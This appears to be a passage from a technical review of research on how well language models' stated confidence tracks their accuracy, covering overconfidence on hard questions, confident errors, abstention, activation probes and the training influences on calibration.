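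The models behind these averages differ widely. The last column of the next table shows how many points of overconfidence each model gained per point of difficulty. An ideal model would score 0, and a model that always reported the same confidence would score about 1.

| Model | Type | Mean true chance | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gained per point of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
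| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 reported much the same confidence whether its answer had to be within one year or 20. The two types overlapped, though, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Claude Sonnet 4. Several chat models were also older or smaller than the reasoning models, so the comparison can't show that reasoning itself made the difference.

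The formulas above give a rough estimate of what we would see if we sorted the same models' answers by confidence. For the reasoning models, *b* is about 0.83 and the average correlation is 0.94, which implies an accuracy gradient of about 1.06. For the chat models, *b* is about 0.27 and the average correlation is 0.48, which implies a gradient of 0.86. These calculations treat each group as a single model, which is crude for the chat models because they differ so much. But the results suggest that the chat models' overconfidence grew steeply with difficulty and did not grow as stated confidence fell.

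LifeEval is probably a favourable test, because guessing an age at death to within a year is obviously harder than guessing it to within 20. In most other subjects, a hard question can look like an easy one.

Michael and colleagues also used five ordinary question sets, with less clear results. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from a college admission test, both of which were easy for them. This fits a hard-easy effect, but the sets also differ in subject and format. On another set, HaluEval, the models were overconfident when they rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of which were false. Accuracy there is the share of supplied answers that were true, so the models' overconfidence reflects how readily they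 accepted false answers and has little to do with difficulty.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen et al., 2025) tested Llama 3 (70B), Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. These levels are a poor guide to how hard the questions were for the models. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, got 49% right in high-school physics and 52% in college physics. Accuracy is a better measure of difficulty, and the models' expected calibration error (ECE) was much larger where accuracy was low.

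GPT-4o's confidence seems to have fallen much less than its accuracy on harder questions. Its accuracy was 95.7% in college biology and 35.0% in expert chemistry. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.0 points in biology and 48.5 in chemistry. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was between 91.7% and 99.7% in biology and at most 83.5% in chemistry. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every confidence level in chemistry, its mean confidence was only 8 to 16 points lower there than in biology, while its accuracy was 61 points lower.

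Xu and colleagues compared these results with Moore and Healy's (2008) data on people and concluded that the models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. However, they didn't have the questions from the human study, so the models and the people answered different questions.

The researchers suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging one's chance of success, so they separated the two tasks, a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. In one prompt, the model estimates how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, and it answers them in a separate prompt. In the quiz method, the model also estimates its score out of ten, but in the same prompt in which it answers.

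| Model and subject | Accuracy | ECE, confidence in each answer | ECE, quiz | ECE, answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, expert chemistry | 31% | 50.7 | 47.2 | 22.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, expert chemistry | 32% | 51.8 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o, expert chemistry | 35% | 48.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3, college biology | 90% | 1.4 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, college biology | 87% | 4.2 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
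| GPT-4o, college biology | 96% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The accuracy figures come from the ordinary method, with a confidence for each answer, and differ slightly under the others. In expert chemistry, the answer-free method more than halved the error for all three models. For GPT-4o, the quiz format alone accounts for over half of the improvement. For the other two, nearly all of it came from separating the estimate from the answers. Averaged over all nine combinations of subject and level, the error fell from 27.0 to 14.5 points for Llama 3, from 33.2 to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 23.2 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. (The paper credits GPT-4o with a reduction of 58.4%, but its results for individual subjects show that this figure belongs to Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.)

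On easy questions, the method made Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet worse calibrated. A model that gets 90% right can overstate its accuracy by at most 10 points, so Llama 3's error of 17 points means it had become underconfident on at least some questions. Part of the benefit on hard questions therefore came from lower confidence on all questions, which corresponds to a smaller *a* in the formula above.

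But confidence also became more sensitive to difficulty. Xu and colleagues emphasise this for GPT-4o, and judging by their figures, the same seems true of the other models. Llama 3's answer-free estimates averaged at least 73% in college biology and at most 56% in expert chemistry, a difference of 17 points or more. With the ordinary method, the difference was probably 7 to 10 points.

The method gives one number for ten questions, which seriously limits its use for deferral. A system could use that number to decide whether to hand over the whole batch, but not to decide which of the ten answers to check.

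Stated confidence also changed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Xu and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, though their accuracy stayed about the same. A company that changes its model's role may therefore need to reset its confidence threshold, even if the questions are the same.

### Standard and hard benchmarks

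*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in more recent models. The researchers gave 38 tasks to twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had them rate their confidence from 1 to 10 after each answer, and treated the ratings as approximate probabilities. Confidence was too high almost everywhere. Larger models were less overconfident on the standard tasks, but even the largest remained badly miscalibrated on the hard ones.

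The larger gap on hard tasks could partly be due to differences in content and format between the hard and standard tasks. The standard tasks come from BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tests that includes finding a checkmate in one move and translating proverbs. The hard tasks come from separate benchmarks, most of them meant to challenge leading models, though one is ETHICS, a test of moral judgment from 2021. The hard tasks were harder in practice, since the six main models got between 27% and 52% of them right. LifeEval is better evidence of the effect of difficulty, although its models are older.

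Bhattacharyya and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well the models' ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones. They used the best rating for each type of task, which was not always confidence. After they controlled for task type, difficulty had no significant effect on AUROC, though this doesn't rule out an effect. A confidence gap can therefore grow on hard tasks without a clear loss of the ability to pick out errors. The exception was reasoning, where errors were harder to predict on hard tasks than on standard ones.

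The models rated six things besides confidence, including how much effort a task took and how able they were to do it. High effort ratings predicted errors, often better than low confidence did. On the hard tasks, the best single rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 6.7 points of AUROC for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. Choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates such gains, but effort outperformed confidence often enough that luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

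Considering effort also helped some models decide when to abstain. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to answer every hard question, it got 28.2% right. When it could decline after considering its confidence, it got 35.2% of the questions it answered right, and when it considered effort instead, 39.4%. Gemini 3 Flash hardly benefited from considering effort, going from 52.4% to 53.0%. Its ratings contained information about which questions it would get wrong, but it made little use of that information when deciding whether to abstain.

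### The Dunning–Kruger comparison between models

Some researchers compare whole models to see whether the weakest are the most overconfident. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) tested four models on 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks and concluded that poor performers were far more overconfident. They liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect in people.

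| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | Reported standard deviation of confidence | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +18.6 | 16.1 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 | 41.0 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27.0 | 6.8 | 14.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72.4 | 9.4 | 20.3 |

The conclusion depends on Kimi K2, because among the other three models, the most accurate had a larger gap than the second most accurate. Kimi K2's results are hard to believe. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four options per question, it scored 6.6%, while the other models scored 76% to 89%. Guessing on all 1,500 questions would almost always give a score within three or four points of 25%, so the most likely explanation is that the researchers' software often failed to read Kimi K2's answers correctly.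 The same fault could explain its 3.9% on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, where the others scored 46% to 60%.

The standard deviations reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 are larger than is possible on a scale from 0 to 100 with the reported means. For a mean of *m*, the standard deviation can be at most √(*m*(100 − *m*)), which occurs when every report is either 0 or 100. The last column of the table gives this maximum. If the means are right, some of the recorded values must have been outside the scale, which again suggests errors in reading the models' output. Ghosh and Panday nevertheless cite Claude Haiku 4.5's standard deviation of 41.0 as a sign that it adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the question. The correlation between its confidence and its correctness was only 0.14, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.18.

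Even with sound data, a comparison of this kind would show little about self-knowledge. If all models report about 95% confidence, the least accurate will have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares different models on programming questions, and also the same model across programming languages. It reports the effect in both comparisons, though less clearly for very small models, which did badly and were overconfident throughout. The comparison across languages is closer to the hard-easy effect because it keeps the model the same. It is also more relevant to deferral, where a system usually has one model and must choose among that model's answers.

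The LifeEval results also show that high overconfidence does not require low ability. Claude Haiku 3 and o3 guessed almost equally well, with average chances of success of 53.0% and 54.2%, respectively. Yet Claude Haiku 3 was overconfident by 27 points, while o3's mean confidence was almost exactly right.

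## Errors made with full confidence

Errors made with high confidence may be the most dangerous, even if the gap between confidence and accuracy is wide at low confidence. A reader who might check an answer marked "55% sure" probably won't check one marked "99% sure". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve the word "hallucination" for wrong answers that express no doubt, because these give the reader no cue to check. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, call wrong answers with unusually high confidence "delusions" and report that they are harder to remove than other errors.

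### The size of the gap and the number of errors

Overconfidence can be worst at low confidence while most errors occur at high confidence. The first statement concerns the gap per answer, and the second concerns the number of wrong answers. Suppose an invented model gives 1,000 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Mean confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Errors | Errors if calibrated |
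|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 900 | 80% | +17 | 180 | 27 |
| 85% | 100 | 45% | +40 | 55 | 15 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy is more than twice as wide at 85% confidence as at 97%, but 180 of the 235 errors occur at 97%. Someone who took the confidence at face value would find 153 more errors than expected at 97% and 40 more at 85%. The answers at 85% are still the best place to start checking, since 55% of them are wrong, compared with 20% at 97%. However, checking all 100 of them would miss the 180 errors made at 97%.

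The wording of real answers shows the same pattern. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail missing ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Two raters checked each answer for hedges such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The percentages imply about 128 errors in 200 hedged answers and 390 in 969 unhedged ones. But most of the unhedged errors were plain statements, and only 2.1% of all wrong answers used words like "definitely".

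Where most errors fall depends on how often a model reports low confidence. In the invented example, the answers at 85% would contain most of the errors if they made up more than about 27% of all answers. Current models differ widely. In Sánchez's test on clean folders, GPT-5.6 Sol made all of its roughly 21 errors at 90% confidence or above, while Fable 5 made about 5 in that range and 7 at 80–89%. On the authorship test, about 95% of Claude Opus 5.5's errors had a stated confidence below 25%. Errors are therefore concentrated at high confidence mainly in models that almost always report high confidence.

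### How the signal changes the count

The number of confident errors also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Xu, Yang and colleagues counted an error as confident if its confidence exceeded the average for the model's right answers. They applied several measures to the same answers to TriviaQA questions from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The share of errors that counted as confident was 21% by token probability, 32% by agreement between samples and about 77% by stated confidence.

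Many errors made with high stated confidence look doubtful by another measure. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines an Apple language model that runs on users' devices, where stated confidence averaged about 99%. Comparing five answers to the same question identified errors much better than stated confidence did. On trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.19 higher than that of the best signal the researchers could get from a single answer.

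Repeated sampling fails, however, when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original answer. They tested *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much the meaning varies between samples, with four models and two question sets. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

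That collapse follows almost by definition, because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. They did not select the errors by token probability, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63. Tan and colleagues also compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

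A model may also repeat an error because the question uses a word in a special sense that nobody has explained. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests this on synthetic questions, Reddit posts and legal contracts. Without the definitions, the confidence scores of a model called Jev ranked its errors poorly, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.66. With the definitions, the same scores flagged errors well. The definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the improvement may not come from better confidence scores alone.

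### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Models sometimes make confident errors even when they have the information needed to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors. They took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked each one again after a short preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project. They then collected the wrong answers.

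The researchers measured certainty in three ways: by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. They called a wrong answer certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain.

These errors were a much smaller share of all answers. With the child's preamble, Mistral-7B got wrong 691 of the 19,607 trivia questions it had shown it could answer. About a fifth of those errors, or roughly 0.7% of the questions, were certain by token probability. "Certain" meant only a probability above 0.5, which is far from full confidence. The version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions provides stronger evidence. About a fifth of its errors, or 1.5% of the questions, had a probability of 0.9 or more.

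Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In two of the paper's six examples, the answer marked wrong looks right. "Species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area, but the key had "biodiversity". Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 version of *Lost in Space*, but the key had June Lockhart, who played her in the 1960s. Such mistakes are probably more common among confident errors than among other errors, because a model is more likely to be confident when its answer is right.

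Simhi and colleagues argue that high-certainty errors are not noise, because many of the same questions produced them under two different preambles. For Mistral-7B on trivia, the overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. However, a faulty answer key would also produce errors on the same questions each time. The overlap was 23% among the lowest-certainty errors, so confidence explained little of the consistency for this model. The contrast was clearer in the instruction-trained version, where the overlap was 36% for high-certainty errors and 14% for the lowest-certainty ones.

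In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extend this work by sorting errors by whether the model can give the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. To test the first distinction, they used *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards true answers. Steering corrected 13–21% of errors on trivia questions the model had previously answered correctly every time, but only 5–7% on those it had never answered correctly. Because steering adds no facts, the difference suggests that the models held some of the answers they failed to give.

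The errors also appeared with ordinary preambles. Gemma-2-9B had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a "pentahedron", but changed its answer to "pentagon" when told to be "fully correct and factual". Depending on the model, the preamble and the question set, models gave wrong answers to 4–14% of the questions they could answer correctly. On average, 9–43% of those errors were made with certainty.

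Most errors come from questions that a model cannot answer. Mistral-7B never gave the right answer to 7,650 of the trivia questions in *HACK*. It always answered another 15,493 correctly, but adding realistic preambles led to errors on about 765 of them. Roughly 135 of those errors had high certainty, as measured by token probability. Wrong answers to the 7,650 may also have been confident, but *HACK* measured certainty only on questions the model could answer.

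Both papers report that systems which abstain when certainty is low miss many of these errors. This is partly because the researchers selected the errors for their high certainty. Comparing methods is more informative. In *HACK*, probes that read internal activations caught a larger share of the high-certainty errors than certainty-based methods did, and prompts designed to make the model more careful caught the smallest share. Giving a probe extra examples of high-certainty errors during training improved its results by only 1–5%.

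### What abstention leaves behind

Kim and colleagues point out that as models learn to express uncertainty, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones. This is a *selection effect*. If the invented model withheld every answer it gives at 85% confidence, the share of errors made at 97% would rise from 77% to 100%, but their number would stay at 180. A rising share of confident errors can therefore be a sign that abstention is working. It also means that a detector that relies on expressed doubt has fewer errors to find.

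Kim and colleagues' own test offers some support. They reworded each question in up to 30 ways, and varied the instructions and the randomness of the output. They called an error a *semantic illusion* if any version produced the right answer, and a *confabulation* if every version produced a wrong answer with no expression of doubt. If no version produced the right answer but at least one produced an expression of doubt, they counted the error as expressed uncertainty.

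| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With an added instruction that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Confabulations or illusions missed by detectors, before | 34% | 36% | – |
| Confabulations or illusions missed by detectors, after | 50% | 36% | – |

The last two rows are averages over seven uncertainty-based detectors. The few confabulations that remained after the instruction was added were harder to detect, as expected from the selection effect, although results varied greatly between detectors.

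A single "I don't know" to any version of the question was enough to reclassify an error, even if the model still answered the original question confidently. The fall from 36% to 4% therefore does not mean that abstention would remove most confabulations in practice. The share of semantic illusions could only rise, because an extra instruction gave each model more chances to be right.

Xu, Yang and colleagues demonstrate this more directly. They compared a model's answers with those of three other models and kept an answer only if one, two or all three supported it. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 on trivia, with confidence measured by token probability.

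| Supporting models required | Right answers kept (% of questions) | Errors left (% of questions) | Confident errors left (% of questions) | Confident share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.8 | 8.3 | 29% |
| One | 62.2 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Two | 48.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 63% |
| Three | 31.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 68% |

Voting removed most of the confident errors but a larger proportion of the others, so the confident share of the remaining errors rose. This share also rose for the other three models. When Xu, Yang and colleagues prompted models to decline questions they could not answer, the models were also less likely to decline questions that had produced confident errors than those that had produced other errors. The difference remained after the researchers trained the models to reply "I don't know" to questions they had got wrong.

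The selection effect is not inevitable, however. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 532 yes/no questions. When the model had to answer, 36.1% of its answers were wrong, and 21.1% were wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80%. A second prompt let it abstain if a question was too vague to answer responsibly. Errors then fell to 10.9% of the questions and confident errors to 2.8%, so the share of errors that were confident dropped from 58% to 26%. But the model answered only 43% of the questions, and the number of right answers halved.

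The second prompt may have lowered the model's stated confidence as well as changing which questions it answered. If a system abstains only when its confidence is low, every remaining error is a confident one. But abstention can also remove confident errors if it relies on something other than the confidence signal, such as whether the question contains enough information.

### What a better low end could fix

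With its low end corrected, the invented model would report 45% where it now reports 85%. The insurer's 80% rule would then send those 100 answers to staff and stop 55 errors from going through. The other 900 answers would still contain 180 errors, so the error rate among accepted answers would fall only from 23.5% to 20%. Correcting the top end, by reporting 80% instead of 97%, would show users the risk but not which answers were wrong.

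Removing those 180 errors selectively requires a signal that separates them from the 720 right answers. When an error changes from one sample to the next, that variation is such a signal. A model that took it into account could report lower confidence in those answers, so that a threshold could catch them. When a question lacks a key detail, the model could ask for it. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested did so for about a third of the incomplete questions and usually answered the rest without mentioning the missing detail.

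Detecting self-consistent errors requires a different signal. Tan and colleagues' probes detected them with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same question set. Adding a probe that read a second model's activations raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model helps because models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the much larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases.

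If no available signal separates an error from the right answers, the model needs better information. Xu, Yang and colleagues gave three models 20 relevant passages for each trivia question, which cut confident errors by 65–72% and other errors by 55–69%. Yona and colleagues argue that most past progress on factual questions similarly came from models learning more facts rather than getting better at recognising what they did not know.

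## Why a model's confidence does not fall far enough

A model's confidence *c* may be too high everywhere, or it may fall too little as the model's chance of being right, *p*, falls. In the formula *c* = *a* + *bp* + noise, the first problem is a large *a* and the second is a slope *b* below 1. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for overconfidence: models can't detect gaps in their own knowledge, training rewards confident answers, models favour their own answers, and models use only a small part of the confidence scale. Not all of these can explain why the gap between confidence and accuracy widens as accuracy falls.

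### Gaps in knowledge

Sun and colleagues attribute the steep fall in their models' accuracy to gaps in the models' knowledge. A person who reads a question about a Roman emperor may realise that she knows little about Roman history. A language model, they argue, cannot recognise such a gap, because it picks the answer that best fits its training data and estimates its accuracy from the same data, which contain no sign of the Roman figures they leave out. The estimate therefore gets worse as questions move further from the training data.

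Errors on such questions are hard to avoid. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a model trained only to predict that text will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their 2026 paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds that patterns that recur throughout the text, such as grammar, do not cause unavoidable errors of this kind.

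But a model need not be confident when it makes an unavoidable error. Kalai and colleagues also argue that learning to predict text tends to make a model's probabilities roughly calibrated. A model that guesses a birthday could still give its guess a probability near 1 in 365.

Sun and colleagues' argument also does not fully fit their own data. If gaps in a model's knowledge left no sign inside it, the model would be as confident on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, and the resulting errors would appear at high confidence. But GPT-4o's accuracy dropped sharply as its stated confidence fell from 100% to 90%. The model must have had some internal signal of the difficulty, though one too weak to lower its confidence far enough.

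Some models can also detect when something is unfamiliar. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that allowed the reply "NA" for an unknown species. GPT-5 nano wrongly classified 0.5% of the names, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5, 4% for Grok 4 and 92% for Llama 3.2 (3B). A model that always replied "NA" would score perfectly on invented names, so the result needs a matching test on real species. An unfamiliar name is also easier to detect than a missing fact about a familiar one, and the case that Sun and colleagues describe is closer to the latter. Still, the range of results shows that language models do not inherently fail to detect missing knowledge.

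### What activations reveal about errors

Missing knowledge leaves a trace in a model's internal activations, and a probe that reads them can partly predict the resulting errors. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on three open-weight model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had a model answer each question 50 times to find how often it was right, then trained a probe to predict this rate from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy across groups of questions. On new questions, the best probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy.

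The prompts in this test did not mention confidence. Miao and Ungar conclude that models already contain the information needed for good calibration but fail to use it when they state their confidence as a number.

Part of their evidence is that the direction in activation space that best predicted accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that best predicted stated confidence. This is limited evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular, and signals along perpendicular directions can be strongly correlated.

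In one attempt to correct stated confidence, researchers used a probe to estimate the model's accuracy and then adjusted the model's activations until its stated confidence matched the estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Some of the gain could have come from lowering overconfident reports in general, which doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong.

Other results suggest that activations contain only limited information about errors. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, trained linear probes on Google's Gemma 4 31B as it answered multiple-choice factual questions. The best probe for correctness had an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly the same as combining the model's token probabilities with two forms of stated confidence. A more complex probe might find more. But if 0.66 is close to the limit, a model whose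 stated confidence reflected everything in its activations would still give many wrong answers more confidence than right ones. That would support Sun and colleagues' claim that a model cannot detect some of what it lacks.

Probes have done better on *agents*, models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) gave three small coding models tasks in a Linux shell, an SQL database and Python, for nine combinations of model and task.

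| Confidence signal | AUROC across the nine combinations |
|---|---|
| Token probability, averaged over the run | 0.45–0.70 |
| Changes in token probability during the run | 0.58–0.80 |
| Better of two methods that read activations | 0.70–0.84 |

The better of two methods that read activations beat the better alternative in all nine combinations, by 0.03 to 0.14. Choosing between the two methods after seeing the results slightly overstates their advantage, but one of them won eight of the nine comparisons by itself. Mammen and colleagues did not test stated confidence, so their results do not show how much better reading activations is than asking the agent how confident it is.

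An agent also sees the results of its actions, so a probe might predict failure because the activations reflect an error message rather than an estimate of the model's own ability. The distinction hardly matters for deferral, since a system can use either kind of information, but it matters for the dispute about missing knowledge because an error message provides a sign of failure that an ordinary question lacks.

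### Training that rewards assurance

A common way to grade a model is to give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, the expected scores are

$$\text{guess: } p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p,$$
$$\text{“I don't know”: } 0.$$

If a benchmark gives zero points for both wrong answers and abstentions, guessing scores better on average than abstaining, even when the guess has only a 5% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the influential benchmarks are graded this way. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure, and tuning models to do well on these benchmarks will encourage guessing. Subtracting points for wrong answers would make abstaining the better choice below some level of confidence.

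This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they state 95% confidence in those answers. If a grader scores only the answer, a guess gets the same score whether the model's stated confidence is 5% or 95%. The incentive therefore produces more doubtful answers without pushing their stated confidence up or down.

Training on human preferences could be what pushes confidence up. In this training, a *reward model* scores the language model's replies by predicting how much people will like them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a finding by Leng and colleagues (2025) that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. Rewarding confident replies would raise the language model's confidence on easy and hard questions alike, which corresponds to a larger *a*.

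If this later training is responsible, models should be better calibrated before it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open-weight models before and after this training, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The *base* version of each model has learned only to predict text, while the *instruction-tuned* version has also learned to follow requests and hold a conversation.

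| Average over six models | Base | Instruction-tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of token probability | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| ECE of stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Calibration got worse by both measures, although the tuned models were more accurate. For token probability, the chat format accounted for only about a sixth of the decline in calibration, and tuning for the rest. The two versions of a model share most of their factual knowledge, so gaps in that knowledge cannot explain why the tuned version is so much worse calibrated. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error in a talk of the same name. Comparing the two versions can't confirm this, because instruction tuning combines several kinds of training.

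Training can't be the whole explanation for poor stated confidence either, since the base models already had an average ECE of 0.39. That figure calls for some caution, because the researchers asked for a percentage for each of the four options. Three quarters of the answers were therefore wrong by design, which leaves a lot of room for overconfidence. A base model has also had little training in following instructions and may not treat a request for a percentage as a question about its answer.

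### The effect of ownership

The same paper reports a direct test of whether models favour their own answers. The researchers showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared in the user's message in one version and as the model's own earlier reply in the other.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Increase when the answer was the model's own, six open-weight models (points) | Increase for GPT-5.2 (points) |
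|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 16 | 8 |
| Stated percentage | 18 | 11 |
| Verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" | 27 | 22 |

The model's knowledge, its training and the confidence scale were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from whether the answer was attributed to the model or to a user. *Sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the users' answers. The researchers suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own answers because it produced them.

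One remedy is to present the model's answer as if the user had proposed it, then ask the model how confident it is in that answer. This requires no retraining, and it reduced ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the confidence measure. The improvement was smaller on TruthfulQA, at 6 to 8 points.

Ownership accounts for only part of the overconfidence. Confidence in the four options should total 100%, but it totaled 198–315% when the answers were the model's own and still 135–243% when they were the user's.

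The experiment may also differ from ordinary use. The researchers labelled each of the four options as the model's own answer, including three that it would not have chosen. The results therefore show how a model responds to an answer labelled as its own, and the effect could be larger or smaller for answers it chose itself.

The gap between a model's confidence in its own answers and in a user's seems to be largest where confidence should be lowest. Many wrong answers had a confidence near zero when they came from the user but up to 60% when they came from the model. This is partly because high ratings have limited room to rise and partly because the lowest ratings contain random error.

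Producing an answer may interfere with confidence in another way. Miao and Ungar compared the activations that accompany high confidence with those that accompany high accuracy. The two patterns were weakly aligned when Qwen2.5-7B only rated its chance of solving a problem (cosine similarity up to +0.26), but opposed when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply (as low as −0.63). This fits the improvement that Xu, Wen and colleagues saw on hard questions when they asked for estimates in a separate prompt.

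### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B computes its stated confidence by altering its activations at one position in the text at a time. Changes at the line break just after the answer had a large effect on stated confidence, while changes just before the answer, at the position that produces its first word, had none.

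In another test, researchers took the model's activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them after a high-confidence answer. The model's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The model seems to assess its answer as soon as it finishes writing it, before the prompt asks for a rating, and to retrieve that assessment later.

The assessment differs from the token probabilities. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. This helps explain why stated confidence and token probabilities so often disagree.

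Kumaran then examined what the assessment measures by having eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. In Gemma 4, a probe that read activations right after the answer predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66.

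Stated confidence should predict a model's later choice somewhat better than it predicts correctness, because the rating and the choice come from the same model. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence thus contained something that influenced whether the model stood by an answer but was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

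The evidence is less clear for the four reasoning models. They showed the same difference between predicting the choice and predicting correctness, but token probability is a poor benchmark for them because much of their uncertainty arises before the final answer. In four of seven comparisons, their stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did.

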